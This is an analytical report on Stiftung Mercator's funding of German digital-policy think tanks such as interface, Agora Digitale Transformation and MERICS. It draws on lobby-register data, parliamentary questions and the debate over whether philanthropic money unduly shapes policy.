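*From Crisis to Renewal*, a policy brief interface published in April 2026, is the paper closest to Mercator's new interest in market power. It is about AI's impact on the "information ecosystem", specifically the AI summaries that search engines show above or instead of links. News sites can lose readers because people who have read the summary may not click through to the source. On the day it published the brief, interface sent members of the Bundestag and the digital ministry an 18-page paper,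 almost certainly the same one.

interface's demands start with competition policy. It wants authorities to apply existing competition and digital law to AI summaries, and lawmakers to develop that law further. In the longer term it suggests compulsory "nutrition labels" for AI content, with information on the quality of the sources and the origin of the data, and more funding for independent journalism. The order makes sense, since authorities can use existing powers much sooner than parliaments can create new ones. Labels would also do little for a publisher whose readers never leave the search page.

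The register shows whom interface contacted and what it asked for, but not whether anyone acted on those requests. Stronger evidence of influence would be a bill or an official explanation that cites one of the papers, or a new rule that closely follows a proposal interface made first. The entries for these two papers contain neither kind of evidence.

There is better evidence of access. interface is a member of the National Cyber Security Council and says its staff appear before Bundestag committees as expert witnesses. But access doesn't always lead to success. interface called the German law that applies the EU's NIS-2 cybersecurity directive a wasted opportunity that left Germany with fragmented rules. Cybersecurity also isn't among the purposes of Mercator's gifts, although core funding may support it.

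For 2025, interface declared between €30,001 and €40,000 in lobbying expenses, about 1.5 percent of its spending, and the equivalent of 0.3 full-time posts. For 2022, SNV had declared €110,001 to €120,000 and between 11 and 20 people. The drop probably has more to do with how the register counts staff than with a retreat from politics, because the newer entries measure working time instead of the number of people involved. The declared sum can also include very little of the research behind a paper, which can matter more to politicians than the email that delivers it.

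None of the nine legislative projects in interface's June 2026 lobbying register entry is about the AI Act or the safety of general-purpose models. AI appears mainly in the projects on computing clusters, search summaries and worker training, the last of which calls for better monitoring of AI talent. But the register covers only lobbying of German federal politics, so it wouldn't include work on the AI Act aimed at Brussels.

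The research on AI talent has another main sponsor, the Carl Zeiss Stiftung, which gave between €260,001 and €270,000 in 2025 for work on the strengths and weaknesses of Germany and Europe in attracting skilled AI workers. So even within interface's AI programme, Mercator is not the only large funder.

### Rules on independence and company money

interface doesn't fund individual projects with company money and limits individual company donations to 5 percent of its total budget. It also generally refuses support from companies that its work directly affects. Company donations made up only 1 percent of its income in 2024. The largest was €25,000 from Siemens, far below the limit of roughly €115,000.

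The rules leave some gaps, however. HiSolutions, a consultancy that sells IT security services, gave €10,000 in 2024 for the cybersecurity programme. This may comply with the wording of the rules, since a programme is broader than a project, but the firm has a clear interest in security law. The limit on donations also doesn't cover fees, such as those GOPA and Rhodium paid for work on chips.

Foundations with links to companies also count as charitable funders. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, which gave €100,000 in core funding, owns most of the Bosch group, which makes chips. The low figure for company donations therefore understates how much money comes from bodies with business ties, though this doesn't mean that any of these funders influenced a paper.

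According to interface, none of its funders influences its topics, methods, proposals or public positions. This is plausible for methods and conclusions but harder to accept for topics, because Mercator's gifts went partly to named programmes. Even if interface designed these programmes alone, Mercator's choice of which to fund affects which of them can grow. The register doesn't show how much of Mercator's money was core funding.

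Wolfgang Rohe, Mercator's former chairman, is listed on interface's advisory board as the foundation's representative, alongside Ben Scott of Luminate. The members and the managing board are responsible for strategy and daily work, so an adviser can't order a change of course on his own. He can still make the funder's views known early, which the promise of independence doesn't rule out. interface publishes the amount and purpose of each funder's support, which helps outsiders look for conflicts of interest, but its transparency page lists no outside body that checks whether it follows its own rules.

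At the end of 2025 interface had €875,000 in equity, almost as much as it received from Mercator that year. It could probably survive for some months without the foundation's money while it looked for a replacement, which also makes it easier to publish something Mercator dislikes.

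## The think tanks it founded, and the criticism of its influence

interface existed for more than a decade before Mercator became its largest known donor. With its partner organisations the foundation goes a step further and creates the adviser itself. Two of them matter for digital policy: Agora Digitale Transformation, which works on how the German state should organise itself for the digital age, and MERICS, a research institute on China. Critics have concentrated on the first, and on an older climate think tank that served as its model.

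### Why the foundation sets up its own organisations

According to Stiftung Mercator's *Partner organisations*, the aim is to build new institutional expertise and achieve "the greatest possible systemic impact". A project grant usually ends after two or three years and its staff move on, whereas a permanent organisation can wait until an election or a bill makes its subject urgent.

The foundation puts a lot of money into this model. In 2025 it approved €7 million for one partner organisation, the Bildungsnetzwerk China, which promotes teaching about China in German schools. That was more than a tenth of all the funding it approved that year.

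Stiftung Mercator doesn't always keep the institutions it founds. Its *Committed to a resilient democracy and society* reports that three universities took over a research centre in the Ruhr at the end of 2024 and now pay for it themselves. A climate research institute that Mercator had helped to found became part of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

### Agora Digitale Transformation

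The digital think tank follows the model of two climate policy think tanks, Agora Energiewende and Agora Verkehrswende, which work on energy and transport. Both pair their analysts with a council of people from politics, public administration, business, research and civil society. The council helps them identify conflicts early and see which compromises might hold. In Stiftung Mercator's *Stefan Heumann leitet künftig die neue Agora Digitale Transformation* (2022), the foundation's then chairman, Wolfgang Rohe, promised to apply this model to digital policy.

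Carla Hustedt, who headed the digital programme, and her team held about 100 conversations with people in the field to prepare for the founding. They heard that knowledge didn't reach the right places, that people overlooked how subjects were connected, and that Germany and Europe had no overall strategy. Hustedt herself complained that the state ran individual projects to limit damage instead of thinking ahead.

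The first director, Stefan Heumann, came from SNV, which he had joined in 2013 and where he sat on the managing board. He planned to stay on its advisory board. He had also served on the Bundestag's commission of inquiry into AI. He took over the new think tank in January 2023 and still ran it in July 2026. Since Rohe advises interface, the foundation and both think tanks are connected through a few people. This is common in a small field, but a ministry that hears the same thing from both think tanks may not be hearing two independent opinions.

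Mercator's payments have been well below the €1.7 million a year that its five-year grant of €8.6 million implies. Lobbyregister's *Agora Digitale Transformation gGmbH* (2026) puts Mercator's gifts for 2025 at €1.08 to €1.09 million. Lobbyregister's *Agora Digitale Transformation gGmbH* (2024) lists only €840,001 to €850,000 from all donors for 2023. If the 2024 figure was in between, the think tank had received about a third of the grant after three of the five years. So either the grant will last well beyond 2027 or Mercator won't pay all of it.

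In 2025 Mercator supplied around 95 percent of the think tank's gifts. The federal digital ministry gave another €380,001 to €390,000, so Mercator's share of gifts and public grants combined was about 71 percent. The ministry's grant funded E-Valuate, a project to help federal ministries plan their work around the results they want. Six teams carrying out parts of the government's digital strategy, including the AI initiative Mission KI, tried out the project's methods.

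E-Valuate's pilot phase ended in 2025. The think tank's balance sheet shows that its cash fell over the year from €401,000 to €74,000, less than three weeks of its 2025 income. Without a new funder, it will depend almost completely on Mercator.

The think tank's main proposals concern how the government is organised. It lists only one legislative project in the lobby register, the design of a digital ministry or, alternatively, of a post for a minister of state for digital transformation. It sent politicians and ministries five short papers on this between 8 January and 14 March 2025. The papers were well timed, because Germany elected a new Bundestag on 23 February and formal coalition talks began on 13 March. In May the new government set up a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation.

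This is the closest to a visible success, but it is weak evidence of influence because politicians and business groups had been calling for a digital ministry for years. Mercator also funds other work on reforming the state. Stiftung Mercator's *Launch of Initiative for an Effective State* lists the foundation as one of four behind a group of around 50 experts, alongside the Thyssen, Hertie and ZEIT foundations. To credit Agora Digitale Transformation, one would have to find a feature of the new ministry that only it had proposed.

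### MERICS and Chinese technology

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin is older and larger. The foundation set it up in 2013 and, according to MERICS's *Advisory board*, was its only funder until 2018. The institute then began looking for other funders.

By 2024 Mercator's share of the institute's €3.96 million budget had fallen to 52.6 percent, or about €2.1 million, according to MERICS's *Transparency*. The German government now gives €500,000 a year in core funding, and France and Japan support the research through strategic partnerships. The institute also has 56 members, 24 of them from the private sector, who get privileged access to its expertise and together paid €240,000. Mercator has promised €12 million for 2024 to 2028. If that includes the €2.1 million for 2024, almost €2.5 million a year remains for 2025 to 2028, so Mercator's share will fall further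 only if the institute's other income grows faster than Mercator's funding.

Mercator funds MERICS through its programme on Europe's place in the world, but much of the research is relevant to AI policy. MERICS's *Digital China* lists a June 2021 report by Rebecca Arcesati on AI ethics and governance in China. The report's title contrasts lofty principles with conflicting incentives. In November 2023, Arcesati and three colleagues weighed the risks and rewards of European cooperation with China on AI.

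In September 2024 MERICS started the China Tech Observatory. Its first pieces covered the growth of Chinese large language models and the telecoms companies building their own despite a chip shortage. In February 2025 Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi wrote about American efforts to block China's progress in AI and the consequences for other countries. European governments need this kind of knowledge when they decide on export controls, chip subsidies or joint research.

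On 22 March 2021 China sanctioned MERICS, along with several European politicians, researchers and institutions, in retaliation for EU sanctions over the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The measures barred the people concerned from entering mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and restricted business with the country. They made research in China much harder. In February 2024 MERICS published a report by Kai von Carnap on the growing difficulty of getting information out of China.

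Stiftung Mercator has an office in Beijing, so it had a reason to want the institute to be less outspoken. It kept funding the institute and later promised another €12 million. This is modest evidence that the foundation accepts research that loses it goodwill, though in this case the goodwill was that of the Chinese government rather than the German one.

### The charge of undue influence

The argument against political giving by foundations such as Mercator has four premises:

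1. The donor decides which subjects and organisations get money.
2. These organisations advise ministries and members of parliament.
3. Their advice changes what the state does.
4. Nobody elected the donor, and voters cannot remove it.

If all four premises are true, a rich family's charity has more say in public policy than ordinary citizens do. The first two clearly apply to Mercator. The fourth does too, but it applies equally to companies, churches and trade unions. Unions, however, answer to their members, while Mercator answers to a single shareholder. The third premise is the hardest to prove, and the dispute about Agora Digitale Transformation shows why.

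That dispute began in October 2024, when the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) made the most specific attack so far on Mercator's role in digital policy. In *Zum möglichen Einfluss der Lobbyeinrichtung „Agora Digitale Transformation“*, Benkstein, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) put 17 questions to the government about Agora, which they called a "lobby institution". They pointed out that Mercator was Agora's sole owner and that the digital ministry had granted Agora €1.2 million for E-Valuate.

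They also named four senior officials on its council:

- Anna Christmann, the government's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups
- Klaus Müller, the president of the Federal Network Agency, which supervises online platforms in Germany
- Markus Richter, a state secretary in the interior ministry
- Stefan Schnorr, a state secretary in the digital ministry

Schnorr's seat is the most awkward, because his own ministry was paying the think tank.

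The government replied in November 2024 in *Zum möglichen Einfluss der Lobbyeinrichtung „Agora Digitale Transformation“*. It said it knew of two bilateral meetings between state secretaries and the think tank. One was an introductory talk that touched on a planned workshop about a digital budget, and the other was about a possible seat on the advisory council. The government had received no interim report on E-Valuate and planned no further grants in the 2025 budget. It considered the officials' seats compatible with the rules on integrity and state neutrality.

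Parts of this reply give little information. The government gave no reasons for its view of the council seats, and when the AfD asked how much influence the think tank had, the government referred to the lobby register. It also admitted that its list of meetings might be incomplete, because it doesn't record every conversation and usually deletes officials' calendars after they leave office.

Still, the reply contains some evidence against strong influence. The government planned no separate digital budget for 2025, although the think tank had a project on the subject. The government also did not adopt the think tank's thesis that politicians had failed to use the democratic potential of digitalisation.

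The €1.2 million is a problem for the think tank's independence because an organization that gets a quarter of its income from a ministry has a reason to criticize that ministry less. This is a separate problem from donor influence, and if anything, the public money makes the think tank less dependent on Mercator.

The AfD has since widened its criticism to the whole field. *Digitale Diplomatie und Debatten über mögliche Zensur*, a March 2026 question by von Storch, Springer and colleagues, cites a study by the group liber-net that covers more than 330 organisations, from state bodies to foundations and universities. The question concerns alleged online censorship and is too broad to support the narrower claim that Mercator's money steers ministries.

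### Disputes about climate policy and charities

The best-known scandal around a Mercator foundation project concerns climate policy, not digital policy. Patrick Graichen ran Agora Energiewende before he became state secretary in the economics and climate ministry in 2021. In spring 2023 it emerged that he had sat on the panel that chose his best man to head dena, the state-owned energy agency. A parliamentary question published by the Bundestag that year also concerned the family ties and close friendships between the ministry's leadership and staff at Agora Energiewende and the Öko-Institut, an environmental research body. The minister, Robert Habeck, removed Graichen in May 2023.

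Agora Energiewende names Stiftung Mercator and the European Climate Foundation as its founders in 2012. According to Stiftung Mercator's *Executive Board*, Lars Grotewold, who now heads the foundation, helped set up the think tank. But by the time of the dispute Mercator was a minor funder. Agora Energiewende's *Financial Sources* shows that Mercator gave €500,000 of the think tank's €12.0 million in philanthropic funds in 2022 and €1.13 million of €9.2 million in 2023.

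The scandal was about a conflict of interest in a public appointment, and it would have been just as serious without Mercator's funding. It is relevant to digital policy only because the foundation copied the think tank's model in that field. Close contact with ministries makes an Agora useful but also creates the risk of such conflicts. The climate think tanks have plenty of contact with policymakers. LobbyFacts' *Agora Think Tanks gGmbH* (2025) counts 32 high-level meetings with the European Commission.

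The second dispute was about charities in general. The day after the 2025 election, the conservative CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag asked the government 551 questions about the political neutrality of non-profit organisations that receive public money. The best-known organisations in the questions, such as Greenpeace and the protest group Omas gegen Rechts, don't specialise in digital policy. The government replied that it saw no evidence that such organisations formed a "shadow structure".

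This criticism doesn't fit Mercator itself well, because it declared no public grants above €10,000 for 2024 or 2025. It applies more to Agora Digitale Transformation and MERICS, which do take public money. In the 2025 annual report, Mercator's managers wrote that the foundation's partners faced growing pressure to justify their work and secure funding, and that the election had made this worse.

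The foundation had already sought a firmer legal basis for such work. In 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *Stiftung Mercator GmbH* (2025), it asked ministries and members of parliament to amend tax law to state that charities may be politically active and to recognise non-profit journalism and the protection of human rights as charitable purposes. The changes would have benefited the foundation and many of its grantees.

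### The foundation's own lobbying

Stiftung Mercator spent between €190,001 and €200,000 on lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government in 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Stiftung Mercator GmbH* (2026). The work took up the equivalent of three full-time posts. Both figures were the same for 2024, and they cover all the foundation's subjects, including climate and integration. Three of its four declared legislative projects concern digital policy.

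The most ambitious of these is the call to extend the Digital Markets Act to cloud computing and generative AI. The foundation also wants authorities to enforce the act effectively and suggests lawsuits to strip companies of unlawful profits. The second digital project is a five-page paper for the next government on digital sovereignty and European rules, which the foundation sent to members of the Bundestag on 13 March 2025.

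For the third, on an AI transparency register for public authorities, the foundation declares only its exchange with one member of parliament.

Some of these aims match the work of its grantees on market power, AI search summaries and the AI register.

If anything, the dates for the AI register suggest that the foundation did not set this aim for the groups it funds. AlgorithmWatch declared the aim on 24 June 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines umfassenden KI-Transparenzregisters* (2026). Two days later Bündnis F5, an alliance to which AlgorithmWatch belongs, filed almost the same text, according to Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines KI-Transparenzregisters* (2026). Mercator's own entry in the Lobbyregister dates from 27 August.

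Even this order proves little, because organisations had until the end of June 2024 to add their legislative projects under new rules, and the dates may only reflect when each one filed. The Volkswagen Foundation also paid for research on the same idea, with AlgorithmWatch as a partner, according to FÖV Speyer's *AI used by the state*. FÖV Speyer, a research institute for public administration, ran the project from May 2024 to June 2025.

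The foundation and its grantees can come to share aims in at least three ways. The foundation may persuade its grantees, the grantees may persuade the foundation, or the foundation may pick groups that already agree with it. The third is probably the most common, since applicants have to fit the foundation's strategy. A group that dropped or reversed a demand after receiving a grant would be better evidence that money changes positions, but no such case is known among Mercator's digital grantees.

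Selection is still a form of influence, as in the case of interface's programmes.

### How the replies hold up

Defenders of this kind of funding can point to editorial independence, other funders, disclosure, and the much larger sums that companies spend on lobbying. The strength of the first two arguments depends on how much of the money comes from Mercator. For comparison, the table includes the latest figure for Agora Energiewende, from its *Financial sources 2023 2024*.

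| Organisation | Year | From Mercator (€) | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agora Digitale Transformation | 2025 | 1,080,001–1,090,000 | about 71% | declared gifts and public grants |
| MERICS | 2024 | about 2.1 million | 52.6% | budget |
| interface | 2025 | 890,001–900,000 | nearly half | declared gifts and larger public grants |
| AlgorithmWatch | 2025 | 230,001–240,000 | about 12% | income |
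| Agora Energiewende | 2024 | 1.4 million | about 8% | philanthropic funds |

Editorial independence is most credible for AlgorithmWatch, which could continue without Mercator's money, and least credible for Agora Digitale Transformation. The foundation owns Agora Digitale Transformation, provides most of its income and by default can replace its director, although it calls the think tank economically and politically independent. The think tank also has almost no reserves. Its analysts may well write what they like, but their freedom to do so depends on the foundation's continued support.

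MERICS has a written rule that clients, partners and members have no influence on its strategic planning or research results. The rule doesn't expressly mention Stiftung Mercator, which founded the institute and pays half its budget. The institute's record on China is better evidence of its independence than the rule.

Having several funders helps MERICS more than it helps Agora Digitale Transformation. Mercator's share of MERICS's funding fell from all of it to a bare majority in about a decade, and Agora Energiewende has diversified its funding much further. Agora Digitale Transformation could do the same, but it has just lost its only large source of other funding. The other funders also tend to come from the same small group. The Robert Bosch Stiftung supports both interface and MERICS, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung supports both MERICS and AlgorithmWatch. A think tank with three such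 donors is safer if one leaves, but the donors' expectations may not differ much.

The strongest reply to this criticism is that anyone can look up the sums, the owners and the papers that these organisations send to ministries. The AfD based its questions largely on what Agora Digitale Transformation had published about itself. But disclosure only makes influence visible and doesn't reduce it, and the public learns much less about conversations than about money, as the government's incomplete list of meetings shows.

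The digital industry spends far more on lobbying than Mercator and the organisations it funds. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, estimated in October 2025 that the industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions. Mercator, Agora Digitale Transformation, interface and AlgorithmWatch together declared around €400,000 for lobbying in Berlin in 2025. The two figures cover different capitals, and the smaller one excludes most of the cost of the research behind the lobbying. But even if all the money Mercator gave the first four organisations in the table counted as lobbying, it would total about €4.3 million, or 3 percent of the industry's estimated annual spending.

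This is a good defence of Mercator's work on platforms and market power, where large companies have a lot to lose and argue their case at length. An appeal to the common good alone would not be enough, because industry makes the same appeal. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, promises in its *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025) to keep the common good in view alongside its members' interests.

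The defence is weaker for Agora Digitale Transformation, the organisation over which Mercator has the most power. Agora works mainly on how ministries should organise themselves, and there was no large corporate spending on the other side to balance in the debate over a digital ministry, because business groups wanted one too.
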